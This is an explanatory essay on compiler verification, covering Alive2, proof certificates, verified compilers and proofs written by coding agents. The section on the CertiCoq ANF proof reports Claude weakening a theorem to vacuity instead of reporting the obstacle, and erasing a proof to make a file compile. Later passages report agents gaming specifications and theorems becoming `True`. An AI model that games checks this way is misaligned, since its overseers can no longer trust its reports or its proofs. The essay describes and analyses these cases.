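Random testing estimates how often a compiler goes wrong across many programs, but someone about to ship one program mainly wants to know whether the compiler translated that program correctly. In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed checking this after each compilation, which requires no proof about the compiler itself. A second program compares the output with the source and either proves that the output refines the source or produces a counterexample, an execution on which the two behave differently.

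They objected to proving the compiler itself correct because every change to the compiler means redoing the proof, which tends to freeze its design. A validator doesn't depend on how the compiler works, so developers can change the compiler as often as they like.

Pnueli and colleagues tried this on a compiler that turned SIGNAL, a language for control systems, into C. A SIGNAL program defines what happens at each tick of a clock, while the C code needs several steps for the same tick, so the validator compares them once per tick, at a point where the C variables should hold SIGNAL's values. The validator's complicated analyser searches for a proof, and a very simple checker confirms it, so a bug in the analyser can't get a wrong translation accepted.

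### How Alive2 checks a rewrite

Alive2, the tool that supplied LLM-VeriOpt's training reward, does this for LLVM. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Alive2*, describe how it compares a function's IR before and after optimisation. Take a function that doubles an unsigned 8-bit number and then halves it:

```
before                     after
%d = mul i8 %x, 2          ret i8 %x
%r = udiv i8 %d, 2
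ret i8 %r
```

The rewrite looks right, since x·2/2 is x. The signed version is the same rewrite with `mul nsw` and `sdiv` in place of `mul` and `udiv`.

On overflow, unsigned multiplication wraps around at 256, while a signed multiplication marked `nsw` produces poison, LLVM's term for a meaningless value that spreads through later arithmetic. Poison is milder than dividing by zero, which immediately makes the whole run undefined. The compiler can therefore safely do a multiplication early, such as by moving it out of a loop, even if the program turns out not to need the result.

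Alive2 first turns both versions into formulas. For each register it writes one formula for the value and one for when the value is poison. Leaving aside the possibility that `x` itself is poison, they amount to this:

```
                  unsigned                  signed
before, value     ((2·x) mod 256) div 2     (2·x) / 2
before, poison    never                     if 2·x < −128 or 2·x > 127
after, value      x                         x
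after, poison     never                     never
```

Alive2 then passes a series of questions to Z3, a solver that looks for values that make a formula true. Can the new version do something undefined where the old one doesn't? Can it return poison where the old one returns a number? Can it return a different number, or leave different data in memory? For this function, only the different number is a possibility:

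```
unsigned:  is there an x from 0 to 255 with ((2·x) mod 256) div 2 ≠ x ?
signed:    is there an x from −64 to 63 with (2·x) / 2 ≠ x ?
```

For unsigned numbers the answer is yes. If x is 128, doubling gives 256, which wraps to 0, and half of that is 0. The new version returns 128. Every x from 128 upwards fails in the same way, and Alive2 rejects the rewrite and shows one of them. For signed numbers the answer is no. Between −64 and 63 nothing overflows, and outside that range the old version returns poison, so the new one may return anything. The rewrite is valid. (In C the unsigned bug wouldn't appear at this size, because C widens 8-bit numbers before multiplying. It would appear with 32-bit numbers from 2<sup>31</sup> upwards.)

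The check works in one direction only. In *Alive2 Part 1*, Lopes and Regehr describe replacing a function that divides `x` by `y` with one that returns 8888 if `y` is zero and divides otherwise. Alive2 accepts this change because division by zero was undefined in the original. It rejects the reverse change, which would make a defined result undefined.

Alive2's formulas have to be finite, so it copies the body of each loop a fixed number of times and ignores any run that would need more rounds. That number can be hard to choose. If an optimiser combines 32 rounds of a loop into one, Alive2 needs 64 copies of the old body to check two rounds of the new loop. If the new code first goes wrong in round 65, Alive2 accepts it. For code with loops, passing the check means only that there is no error within the bound.

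### What it found in LLVM

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own unit tests, about 36,000 of which exercise IR optimisations. LLVM passed these tests, but that didn't rule out bugs. A typical test only checks that the optimised text contains certain instructions, and whoever wrote the expected text could make the same mistake as whoever wrote the optimisation.

Alive2 reported 121 failures. Fifteen came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests designed to fail when an outside tool is present, and LLVM's developers already knew about some of the others. Lopes and colleagues reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which had been fixed by publication. The largest group of failures, 43, involved `undef`, a kind of undefined value that can differ each time the program reads it. LLVM has since deprecated `undef`.

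One of the bugs was in the way LLVM added four 8-bit numbers:

```
before:   ((a + b) + c) + d
after:    (a + c) + (b + d)
```

The new order lets the processor do two additions at once. LLVM kept the `nsw` flag on every addition when it changed the order. Suppose the numbers are 100, −100, 100 and −100. In the old order the running totals are 0, 100 and 0, all within range. In the new order `a + c` is 200, which overflows and gives poison. On a real processor the sum would wrap around and still come to 0, so running the code would probably not reveal the bug. The danger is that a later pass relies on the false flag, as happened with the photo editor that Tan and colleagues attacked. The developers fixed the bug by dropping the flag.

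Some failures had no single cause. LLVM's manual didn't make clear what `select`, an instruction that picks one of two values, does with poison. There were at least five possible readings, and different parts of LLVM relied on different ones, which together miscompiled real programs. A validator can't choose between the readings, because it needs a definition before it can check anything. Lopes and colleagues asked LLVM's developers about it, and their work led to eight changes to the manual.

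### What it couldn't check

Lopes and colleagues also used Alive2 while compiling five real programs, including SQLite and gzip. Added together, the results for functions that LLVM changed were:

| Result | Before-and-after pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 5,364 | 22% |
| Rejected with a counterexample | 84 | 0.3% |
| Out of time or memory | 5,934 | 24% |
| Used a feature Alive2 didn't support | 12,840 | 53% |

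Most of the 84 rejections came from one faulty rule. The unsupported features were mainly function pointers and some library functions, and developers can add support for these over time. Timeouts are harder to fix. Raising the limit from one minute to five increased the number of accepted pairs by less than 5%.

Difficult arithmetic is one cause of timeouts. Z3 turns an operation on 32-bit numbers into a circuit of single bits, and the circuits for multiplication and division are very large. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. For unsigned numbers, `(x / y) * y <= x` is always true because division rounds down. That argument is simple, but Alive2 still had no answer for 32-bit numbers after two hours.

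Alive2 can also miss bugs in code it does support. It found 29 of 36 known LLVM bugs picked at random. Of the seven it missed, one appeared only after about 65,000 loop iterations, one involved an infinite loop, and five involved memory. Alive2 assumed that a called function never changes its caller's local variables, which is false if the caller has shared their addresses.

### Certificates

Alive2 sees only the two versions and has to work out for itself why they agree. The compiler usually knows why, because it established some facts about the program before changing it. Rinard (1999), in *Credible Compilation*, proposed that each pass should write those facts down in a certificate for a simple checker to confirm, much as Jourdan and colleagues' parser generator did for its tables. Here is a version of Rinard's main example:

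```c
x = 1;  y = 2;  i = 0;
while (i < 24) {
    i = i + x + y;
    g = 2 * i;
}
```

A pass called constant propagation notices that `x` is always 1 and `y` always 2, so it replaces `i + x + y` with `i + 3`. Its certificate contains two claims about the moment just before each test of `i < 24`:

```
fact:       x = 1 and y = 2
relation:   i and g are the same in the old and new programs
```

The checker confirms in two steps that the fact holds before and after every round of the loop. It holds on arrival at the loop because the first line sets both variables. If it holds before a round, it holds afterwards, because the body never assigns to `x` or `y`.

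The checker treats the relation the same way. Both programs start with the same `i` and `g`. If `i` is the same before a round, either both programs continue or both stop. If they continue, the old program adds 1 + 2 and the new one adds 3, so `i` and `g` are still the same afterwards. Both programs therefore leave the loop after the same number of rounds, with the same `g`.

This argument holds for any number of rounds, so a certificate can cover a loop that runs a billion times, whereas Alive2 would check only the rounds up to its bound. The checker also doesn't have to search, so it can be small and fast.

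A failed check can have several causes, and they call for different repairs:

| Cause | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The optimisation is wrong | The pass writes `i + 5` | Fix or discard the new code |
| The certificate is wrong | The pass writes `i + 3` but claims that `y = 3` | Correct the claim and keep the code |
| The checker is too narrow | The pass replaces `i % 3` with 0, which is right because `i` goes up in threes, but the checker has no rules for remainders | Extend the checker |

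A certificate checker rejects all three optimisations, though only the wrong one would have caused harm. A counterexample tells them apart, since the program with `i + 5` ends with `g` at 50 instead of 48, and no such difference exists for `i + 3`. Accepting wrong code is the dangerous mistake for a checker. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2018) guarded against it when they brought certificates to LLVM, by using a checker with a machine-checked proof of correctness.

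Rinard expected certificates to let people use buggy compilers safely, and to let large groups of people who don't trust each other work on the same compiler. Rinard and Marinov's *Credible Compilation with Pointers* describes a design in which every component proves its own changes correct. But someone has to add proof-writing code to every pass, which is a lot of work for a compiler the size of LLVM.

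### Having a language model write the proof

Language models can now do much of that work. Liao and colleagues' tool, Trivet, takes the same before-and-after pair as Alive2 and states in Lean what has to be proved. It splits the problem into cases by where undefined behaviour can arise and proves the routine ones automatically. A coding agent running GPT-5.5 proves the rest. The agent can't change the statement, add axioms or leave gaps, and Lean checks the finished proof. Meanwhile, the model looks for a counterexample, which Lean also checks. This helps distinguish a wrong optimisation from a correct one that is hard to prove.

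One test case was a loop that divides by repeatedly subtracting `b` from `x` and counting the subtractions. The optimised version does one division. For the proof to work, the model had to find that the number of subtractions done plus the number remaining stays the same throughout the loop.

Trivet proved all 74 valid optimisations in the test and refuted 73 of 74 invalid ones. On 30 valid cases without loops and with fixed number sizes, Alive2 proved 20 within two hours. That comparison is biased against Alive2, since half the cases were included because it couldn't solve them within ten seconds. It solved each of the other 15 in under a second, while Trivet typically took nearly eight minutes. So it makes sense to try Alive2 first and use Trivet for what remains. But Trivet so far handles only whole-number arithmetic and a very simple kind of loop, with no memory operations or floating-point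 numbers, so it doesn't yet help with most of the real functions that Alive2 couldn't check.

### A gate for learned optimisers

A validator doesn't depend on how the code was found, so it suits a learned optimiser, whose reasons for a rewrite may be impossible to inspect. As in LLM-VeriOpt, a failed or unfinished check means keeping the old code, which is slower but no less correct. Fang and colleagues point out that nobody then needs to trust the model, though a model whose rewrites are rarely verified won't speed up the code much.

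The cost of rejections is easy to estimate. Suppose every rewrite makes its function u times as fast, and the checker accepts rewrites for functions that take up a share v of the running time. The whole program becomes faster by a factor of

```
1 / ((1 − v) + v/u)
```

If every function takes the same time and every rewrite doubles a function's speed, the program runs twice as fast when the checker accepts all the rewrites. At LLM-VeriOpt's acceptance rate of 88%, it runs 1.79 times as fast. At 38%, Alive2's acceptance rate on LLM-Vectorizer's loops, it runs 1.24 times as fast. Most of the benefit is lost at that rate, and some of the rejected rewrites were probably correct.

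Checking also takes time. Alive2 took over six hours on an eight-core machine to check the changes LLVM made while compiling SQLite, which normally compiles in minutes. That may be acceptable as a final check before releasing software that millions of people will run, but it's far too slow for a programmer who recompiles every few minutes.

With so many rejections, it's tempting to loosen the check. T-LLM Compiler, a 2026 system for optimising code with language models, combines CBMC, a tool that checks C programs up to a bound, with a second language model that acts as a judge. According to Ye and colleagues, it has a false-acceptance rate of 33.8%. If that means that about a third of wrong rewrites get through, the gate is a leaky one. Mikek and colleagues cite error rates for model-written code of 10% to 90%, depending on the model and the prompt. Even at 10%, about one accepted rewrite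 in 28 would be wrong:

```
0.1 × 0.338 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.338) ≈ 0.036
```

A judge like this is useful for deciding which rewrites deserve a closer look, but its approval can't replace a proof.

Strict validators have gaps too. Lopes and colleagues found six bugs in Z3 that could make it give wrong answers, and Alive2's own 23,000 lines of code must also be correct. Such gaps matter more with a learned optimiser, because a search that tries thousands of candidates and keeps the fastest will tend to find them, as Jitskit's agents found the gaps in their benchmark. An ordinary pass hits one only by accident. This is a good reason to prefer proofs that a small checker can confirm when the optimiser is learned.

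### Agents that prove their own optimisations

Ye and colleagues' study of October 2026, which uses the old code as the specification, goes furthest in this direction. The agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, proves that the new function always equals the old one, and this proof serves as the certificate. Lean checks it in a fresh copy of the project, so the agent can't weaken the original function, add a convenient axiom or swap in different compiled code.

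The agent is free to change the whole algorithm, which compiler passes seldom do. One of the test functions looks for a value that makes up more than half of a list. The original counts every value and then searches the counts. The agent's version stops as soon as one count passes half the length of the list, and runs 3.74 times as fast. Stopping early would be wrong if another value could also pass half, so the agent proved that the counts of two different values can't add up to more than the length of the list. The largest speedups, up to 128,292 times, came from using a formula in place of loops that add up numbers.

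The agent made 156 of the 189 small functions faster, 38 of them more than twice as fast. A few huge gains raised the geometric mean speedup across all 189 to 1.85, well above the median of 1.12. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier study that timed pairs of identical programs and measured an average "speedup" of 1.12 from noise alone. Their own timing was more careful, with nine paired runs per function in alternating order, but the smallest of the 156 gains may still be noise.

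When the agent fails to prove a rewrite, it doesn't know whether the rewrite is wrong or the proof is just unfinished, a problem that users of certificate checkers also have. Requiring exact equality also rules out some harmless changes. For example, the agent can't add floating-point numbers in a different order, even where the slight change in rounding wouldn't matter. The study excludes functions that read files or use the network, since Lean has no definition of what those operations do.

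In the whole applications, the rewritten functions ran 1.86 times as fast on average, but the overall gain was only 12%. By the formula above, that would fit if those functions accounted for about 23% of the running time. The agents chose which functions to rewrite by reading the source code, and Ye and colleagues suggest first measuring where the time is spent.

The optimised versions were still nearly seven times slower on average than the C, C++, Go and Rust programs that the agents had translated into Lean, and were faster in only 3 of 51 uses. Across a larger set of 40 programs, the translations passed only 88% of the hidden tests that the originals passed.

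Ye and colleagues suggest a way to avoid both problems for Rust programs. An existing tool called Aeneas turns some Rust programs into Lean functions. An agent could optimise the Rust code directly, have Aeneas translate the old and new versions, and prove the two translations equal. The program would keep the speed of compiled Rust, but users would have to trust Aeneas and the Rust compiler.

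## Proving a compiler correct for every program

A validator has to run again for every program, and it may run out of time on the one that matters. With a verified compiler, someone does the proof once, about the compiler itself, and nobody needs to check its output afterwards. The theorem has this form:

```
for all programs S and C:
    compile(S) = C  and  S is safe   ⟹   C refines S
```

A language has only a few kinds of construct, and a running program takes only a few kinds of step, so a proof that the compiler is correct can cover every program by dealing with each kind once.

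### A compiler for sums

Take a tiny source language in which every program is a sum, such as `4 + 3 + 8`. A program runs by adding its first two numbers until only one number is left. The compiler translates it for a machine that keeps numbers on a stack and has two instructions. `PUSH n` puts n on top of the stack, and `ADD` replaces the top two numbers with their sum. The compiler emits a `PUSH` for the first number, then a `PUSH` and an `ADD` for each of the others:

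```
source program     machine runs      stack afterwards
4 + 3 + 8          PUSH 4            4
7 + 8              PUSH 3, ADD       7
15                 PUSH 8, ADD       15
```

Each source step corresponds to two machine steps. To prove that this always holds, we first define when the remaining sum matches the machine state. They match when the stack holds only the first number of the sum and the instructions left to run are `PUSH n, ADD` for each of the other numbers, in order.

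The two sides match once the machine has run its first `PUSH`. Suppose they match at some point, and the source adds t and n. The machine's next instructions are `PUSH n` and `ADD`, which leave t + n on the stack and the rest of the code unchanged, so the two sides match again. By induction they match after every step, however many numbers the sum has. When the source reaches its answer, the machine has no instructions left and the same answer is on the stack.

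This kind of argument is a forward simulation, and it also exposes bugs. If the machine has 32-bit numbers but the source language doesn't limit the size of numbers, `ADD` doesn't always leave t + n on the stack, so the proof fails at that step.

A forward simulation shows that the machine can do what the source program does. Refinement requires the converse, that the machine does nothing else. For a deterministic machine, the converse follows from the simulation because the machine has only one possible run.

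Programs that never stop need more care, because if the proof let the machine match a source step by doing nothing, an endless source program might "match" a machine that had already halted. The simplest rule is to require at least one machine step for every source step. Optimisations that delete code break this rule, so their proofs also track a number that falls whenever the machine does nothing. Since the number can't fall forever, the machine must eventually take a step.

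### A stronger statement can be easier to prove

Brackets make the proof harder. For `4 + (3 + 8)` the compiler has to follow the structure of the expression:

```
compile(n)      =  PUSH n
compile(a + b)  =  compile(a), compile(b), ADD
```

The obvious theorem is that running `compile(e)` on an empty stack leaves the value of `e` on it. This is true, but a direct induction can't prove it. In an expression such as `a + b`, the value of `a` is already on the stack when the code for `b` runs, and the induction hypothesis covers only empty stacks.

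The solution is to prove more. Write `run(code | stack)` for what the machine does with some code and a stack, with the top of the stack first. The stronger claim covers any stack s and any further code k:

```
run(compile(e), k | s)  =  run(k | value(e), s)
```

For a sum whose two parts have the values A and B, the proof now takes three lines:

```
run(compile(a), compile(b), ADD, k | s)
    = run(compile(b), ADD, k | A, s)       the claim for a
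    = run(ADD, k | B, A, s)                the claim for b
    = run(k | A + B, s)                    what ADD does
```

When k and s are empty, the stronger claim reduces to the original theorem. It is easier to prove because it gives a stronger induction hypothesis for the smaller expressions. Finding the right claim often takes more thought than proving it.

### CompCert and CakeML

CompCert is the standard example of a verified compiler for a real language. It has more than a dozen passes, each with its own proof, and the proofs combine to cover the translation from C's syntax tree to assembly code. For some difficult jobs, such as assigning variables to registers, an unproved program produces an answer and a checker with a machine-checked proof of correctness checks it.

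Paraskevopoulou's post *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the original development at about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. By Leroy's breakdown, 14% of those lines were the compiler, 10% defined the semantics of its languages, and 76% were proof, which is more than five lines of proof for every line of compiler.

In Leroy's early measurements on a PowerPC processor, CompCert's code was on average 12% slower than GCC's with `-O2`. Wang and colleagues measured a 26% gap for their Lean version, but they used different programs and processors, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show how much GCC's advantage has grown. CompCert has still become a production tool qualified for safety-critical avionics software, according to the abstract of a keynote at ECOOP (2026), a programming-languages conference.

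CakeML is a compiler for a functional language in the ML family, verified in the proof assistant HOL4. In *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2026) translate Dafny programs to CakeML, so what a programmer proves about the Dafny source also holds for the machine code. Djinnlang relies on Dafny's ordinary compiler, so it lacks this guarantee about the machine code.

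### A compiler proof written by Claude

Five lines of proof per line of code is a lot to write by hand. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, tested whether a language model could do the writing. The subject was one pass of CertiCoq, a verified compiler for programs written in Rocq's own language. The pass gives every intermediate result a name. In Python it would look like this:

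```
def f(x):                        def f(x):
    return g(x + 1) + 3              a = x + 1
                                     b = g(a)
                                     c = b + 3
                                     return c
```

Compiler writers call the result administrative normal form (ANF). CertiCoq can use a different pass instead, which converts programs to continuation-passing style (CPS). There, a function never returns. It receives an extra argument `k`, the continuation, and passes its result to that:

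```
def f(x, k):
    def rest(b):
        k(b + 3)
    g(x + 1, rest)
```

Paraskevopoulou and Anvay Grover proved the CPS pass correct in 2021, which took several months. A plain simulation doesn't work because the translation adds function calls that have no counterpart in the source. After a source step, the compiled program may have already run some of those calls, while a fresh translation of the new source program still contains them, so the compiled program would have to run backwards to match it. The 2021 proof therefore requires only that the two programs behave alike, under a definition in which running an added call makes no difference.

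Paraskevopoulou had also tried to prove the ANF pass correct, but gave up because it was too complicated and took too long. In February 2026 the job went to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6. At first the model was asked to finish the abandoned proof of about 1,200 lines, and it got stuck repeating similar failed attempts. Paraskevopoulou then had it start again from nothing, using the CPS proof as a template. After a single prompt it worked alone for more than four hours. The whole proof took about 96 hours:

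| Part of the proof | CPS, by people (lines) | ANF, by Claude (lines) |
|---|---|---|
| The pass preserves meaning | 2,243 | 4,755 |
| The choice of new names makes no difference | 1,860 | 1,914 |
| The code that runs follows the rules in the proof | 763 | 864 |
| Theorems for whole programs and separate compilation | 428 | 250 |
| Total | 5,294 | 7,783 |

Paraskevopoulou sent 114 prompts. Many only named the next task or told the model to carry on, but some mattered more. Claude's first version of the main theorem didn't allow for arbitrary code running after the translated expression, the same omission that spoils the simple theorem about the stack machine. Claude fixed this once Paraskevopoulou pointed it out. The first version also assumed that two results would always have different names, which is false if an expression uses the same variable twice. For the hardest cases, Paraskevopoulou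 worked out the argument in words and left Claude to write it in Rocq.

Comparing 96 hours with several months overstates the model's advantage, because the template supplied the method, the definitions and the overall structure. The people who wrote the CPS proof had to invent the technique too, and Paraskevopoulou did not log the time spent supervising Claude. The template could also be misleading. For the part about the code that runs, which was conceptually the simplest, Claude copied the entire CPS proof and tried to fix the errors one by one. Paraskevopoulou eventually corrected two commands by hand, apparently the only proof text that a person wrote.

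### How the model weakened a theorem

The finished theorem covers only source programs that stop. If the source program runs forever, as a server is meant to, the compiled program could stop with a wrong answer without contradicting the theorem. The 2021 proof also covers programs that run forever. Its abstract at SPLASH (2021), another programming-languages conference, reports that such programs still run forever after the CPS pass, and that the pass preserves running time up to a constant factor.

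The usual way to cover endless runs is to give both programs a budget of steps and prove this:

```
source runs out of budget f   ⟹   output runs out of some budget g, with g ≥ f
```

If a source program never stops, it uses up any step budget, however large. The compiled program must then use up arbitrarily large step budgets too, so it never stops either.

This doesn't work for the ANF pass because it can make a program take fewer steps. CertiCoq counts applying one variable to another as three steps in the source (two lookups and a call) but only two in the output. With a budget of two steps, the source runs out while the output finishes, and the output still finishes with any larger budget.

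When Claude ran into this problem, it deleted the condition g ≥ f from the statement and set g to zero instead of reporting the problem. Every program runs out of a budget of zero steps, so the new statement would be true even of a compiler that turned every program into `return 0`. The proof of the new statement was valid, so Rocq correctly accepted it.

The change was found during work on the top-level theorem. If a lemma is too weak, later proofs that use it can expose the problem. No later proof uses the top-level theorem, so a person has to read it to check that it is strong enough. Claude also once made a file compile by erasing a proof, but Paraskevopoulou noticed and told it to put the proof back.

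When asked about the budgets, Claude explained the problem and gave a correct counterexample, but it couldn't find a solution. CakeML's developers solved the same problem by inserting "tick" instructions, which use up budget and do nothing else. By April, Paraskevopoulou had used language models to extend the ANF proof to programs that run forever and to a richer source language. The work was frustrating at times, and GPT-5.4 was considerably better at it than Claude Opus 4.6.

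### Solidus and other attempts without a template

Building a new verified compiler is harder than adapting a proof, because someone has to decide what to prove. Basis, a research organisation, set agents a limited version of this task, which seems to have been beyond the models of the time. A smaller project succeeded in March 2026. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reports that ten agents built a small language with five proved optimisations in a weekend, writing about 7,400 lines of Lean without de Moura touching the code. The listed results include a proved interpreter but no translation to machine code.

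Agents have since taken on much larger proofs. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A compiler proof, however, has to cover every program, not just particular ones as these proofs do.

Solidus is a more ambitious attempt. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes it as an open project to build a verified compiler for Solidity, the most popular language for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Compiler bugs can be expensive there. Paradigm mentions one that led to a theft of more than $50 million in July 2023. The planned compiler has two halves:

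```
Solidity  --- frontend --->  Yul  --- backend --->  EVM bytecode
```

Yul is the intermediate representation of the existing Solidity compiler, solc, and the EVM is the virtual machine that runs the contracts. So far only the backend exists:

| Part | State |
|---|---|
| The bytecode gives the same output as the Yul program for every input | Proved |
| The same holds when the contract calls other contracts | Proved, if their responses are deterministic |
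| Gas and memory layout | Not covered by the theorem |
| The compiler accepts the programs it should | Tested, not proved |
| A formal definition of Solidity | Drafted, probably with gaps |
| The frontend | Not built |

The gap about gas matters in practice because a contract fails if it runs out of gas, the fee charged for each step. Bytecode that satisfies the theorem could therefore still fail by using too much gas. On Paradigm's tests, the backend produces almost three times as much bytecode as solc.

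GPT-5.6 did most of the work through Codex, with help from two other AI systems. It ran for over 1,700 hours, or about ten weeks, and cost roughly $150,000. No person read or wrote any of the code, but people had to make some decisions. The agents spent days trying to prove that the Yul program and the bytecode agree in every possible state of a detailed model of the outside world. Paradigm's team then suggested proving that the two programs agree however the outside world works, as long as it gives both the same answer to the same call. This claim is much stronger but was easier to prove, as with the stack machine.

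The statement of the theorem also kept changing, because nobody knew what could be proved until the work was well under way. People judged which changes were acceptable. When they left that to the agents, the specification tended to drift, or the agents gamed it. Claude's zero budget is a small example of this problem. Paradigm expected that agents would soon manage such a project in a single unattended run, probably by the end of the year.

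Proving the frontend correct requires a definition of Solidity, and none existed apart from the behaviour of solc. Paradigm has drafted one in Lean and set up a public contest in which people score points for finding programs on which the draft and solc differ. An AI agent reviews each submission and either corrects the draft or passes the case to a person. Because solc is the reference, the draft may reproduce solc's bugs.

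A second contest invites people to make the backend's output more efficient. Each entry must prove the same theorem as the current version, so in principle Paradigm can accept code from strangers without trusting them. It still warns that some entries may exploit gaps in the verification to raise their score or introduce hidden faults.

### Automatic proofs with e-graphs

Adam Chlipala, a professor at MIT, prefers building programs from proved rewrite rules to relying on coding agents. His paper *Automatic Checking of Compiler Correctness with E-Graphs* (2026) describes a tool that takes a compiler's definition and automatically searches for a proof that the compiler is correct. The tool uses an e-graph, which stores many equivalent expressions compactly.

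Suppose we want to show that `(x * 2) / 2` equals `x`, for numbers that can't overflow. An ordinary optimiser might first replace `x * 2` with a bit shift, which is faster. But then the multiplication is gone, and a rule for cancelling it against the division no longer applies. An e-graph keeps both versions and records that they are equal:

```
x * 2          =  x << 1
(x * 2) / 2    =  x * (2 / 2)
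2 / 2          =  1
x * 1          =  x
```

The order of the rules then doesn't matter. An e-graph stores shared parts such as `x` only once, so a small e-graph can represent a huge number of expressions. When two expressions end up in the same group, the tool has a proof that they are equal.

A compiler proof can also consist of equations. *Pyrosome* (2025), an earlier framework by Jamner, Chlipala and colleagues, takes this approach. The semantics of a language is a set of equations between programs, and a compiler is correct if it translates equal programs into equal programs. Take a function `square` that returns its argument times itself. In the source language, calling it is equal to running its body:

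```
source:         square(5)       =   5 * 5
after CPS:      square(5, k)    =   k(5 * 5)
```

In CPS the body of `square(x, k)` is `k(x * x)`, so the lower equation follows from the target language's rule for function calls. The proof has to do this for each equation of the source language, which has finitely many equations but infinitely many programs. Equations also work in both directions, so the proof avoids the need to run backwards, which made plain simulation fail for CPS.

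Chlipala believes the new tool is the first that can automatically prove a compiler correct for a language new to it, without hints to guide the proof. Earlier automatic tools, such as Cobalt and Rhodium, worked only for fixed languages. The paper, with Dustin Jamner as first author, will appear at the POPL conference in January 2027.

The tool handles compilers for functional languages, which look quite different from GCC or Clang. They translate a program in stages and keep type information at each stage that rules out crashes. One stage is the conversion to CPS. Another, closure conversion, deals with functions that use variables from the code around them. In the CPS example above, `rest` uses `k`, which belongs to `f`. Hardware has no direct equivalent of this, so the compiler puts `k` in a record and passes the record to `rest` explicitly:

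```
def rest(env, b):
    k = env["k"]
    invoke(k, b + 3)
```

Here `invoke` calls a function together with its record. Proofs about these two stages have taken specialists months, so automating them would save a lot of work. It would also avoid the risk of an agent changing the theorem without anyone noticing, because the tool takes the languages and the compiler as given and only searches for the proof.

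C would be harder to handle with a method based on equations, because refinement works in only one direction. A C compiler may replace `(x + 1) > x` with 1 but may not replace 1 with `(x + 1) > x`, while an equation permits both.

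## Axon, a compiler written and proved by a coding agent

Axon, which Martin Rinard presented in May 2026, is the fullest test so far of whether a coding agent can write a compiler that is both correct and fast. Claude's C Compiler came with no proof, and the Lean version of CompCert is a translation of a compiler that people designed. Rinard, who proposed certificates for compiler passes in 1999, supervised Claude Code for 34 days while it wrote a small programming language, a compiler for it, a model of the processor and the Lean proofs that connect them. He didn't read the verified code.

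### From syntax tree to ARM code

Axon first breaks nested expressions into three-address code, in which each command does one operation, and then turns that into ARM assembly. A line of source might go through these forms:

```
syntax tree        three-address code     assembly
s = s + a * b      t1 = a * b             mul x2, x0, x1
                   s = s + t1             add x3, x3, x2
```

Both translation steps have full proofs. Between them, nine kinds of optimisation rewrite the three-address code. These optimisations are unproved, but each supplies a certificate with its output, and a proved checker tests whether the new program refines the old one. If the check fails, the compiler discards that output and continues with the next pass.

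Axon has 38,188 lines of Lean, of which 30,997 are theorems and their proofs. The optimisations take only about 1,350 lines, half of them for producing certificates. The checker takes about 1,000 lines, plus more than 4,500 lines of proof, but it lets the agent change an optimisation without touching a proof. When Rinard asked the agent to read the generated assembly and suggest improvements, it proposed a better way to choose which variables stay in memory when the registers run out. The change was ready within an hour and made some programs up to 1.85 times as fast.

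### Three theorems

One theorem lists what a compiled program can do: finish normally, stop because it divided by zero or used an out-of-range array index, or run forever. An out-of-range index, which is undefined behaviour in C, is an ordinary error in Axon.

The refinement theorem connects this list to the source program. It states that the source program could have done anything the compiled program does. If the compiled program finishes, its variables and arrays hold the values that the source program would have left in them.

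The totality theorem guarantees that the compiler produces code for every well-formed program, meaning one that passes the type checks, declares each variable only once and avoids a few reserved names. The other two theorems would hold even for a compiler that rejected every program. They would also hold for one that rejected only some programs, which would be harder to notice. For example, an agent that got stuck on the proof for floating-point arrays could make the compiler reject any program that used them.

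Someone still has to check that the theorems are strong enough. When Wang and colleagues had agents translate CompCert into Lean, the first audit found that 1,091 theorem statements had become `True`, which is trivial to prove. The build hadn't caught this, partly because its main file imported none of the translated modules, so it compiled almost nothing. The auditing agents could compare each statement with the Rocq original, but Axon has no original, so a person has to read its theorems and the definitions behind them.

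### What tests, certificates and proofs caught

Tests were mainly a quick way to find obvious bugs before the agent spent hours on a proof. The agent added the Livermore benchmarks, 24 numerical routines originally written in Fortran, on day 18. All of them ran correctly by day 20. Later changes broke some again, and the last wrong result was on day 28.

Testing also caught a bug that a proof could have missed. Axon used register x18, which Apple reserves for its operating system. In a typical machine model, a register keeps its value until the program changes it. A proof based on such a model would succeed, but on a real Mac the operating system could overwrite x18 while the program was using it.

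The certificate checker caught a mistake in an optimisation that moves constants out of loops. The optimisation assumed that if a loop sets a variable to a constant, the variable has that value throughout the loop. Take two loops, where `t` is a temporary variable that nothing else uses:

```
loop 1, each round:    t = 3;  s = s + t
loop 2, each round:    t = 3;  s = s + t;  t = 5;  s = s + t
```

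In loop 1 the assumption is true, so the compiler can set `t` once before the loop. In loop 2, moving both assignments out would leave `t` at 5, and every round would add 10 to `s` instead of 8. The checker accepts the optimisation for loop 1 and rejects it for loop 2. The compiler can therefore keep an optimisation that is wrong in general and use it where it is right.

The proofs caught bugs that depended on unusual combinations of conditions. In one case, the compiler emitted no code for copying a floating-point variable on the stack to one in a register, so the second variable would have kept its old value. A test would reveal this only if the register allocator placed the variables that way, but the proof had to cover every placement and failed until the agent added the missing case.

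### How fast the compiled programs are

On the Livermore benchmarks, Axon's optimised code took 2.18 times as long to run, on average, as code from gfortran, GCC's Fortran compiler, with `-O2`. It was faster than gfortran's unoptimised code on all but three of the 24. The results varied a lot, as these examples show:

| Benchmark | Run time, Axon | Run time, gfortran `-O2` | Compile time, Axon | Compile time, gfortran `-O2` |
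|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional hydrodynamics | 19.6 s | 2.9 s | 102.8 s | 0.14 s |
| Matrix multiplication | 20.2 s | 4.0 s | 2.3 s | 0.12 s |
| Tridiagonal elimination | 20.0 s | 18.8 s | 1.1 s | 0.11 s |
| Finding the smallest element | 20.2 s | 103.8 s | 0.4 s | 0.11 s |

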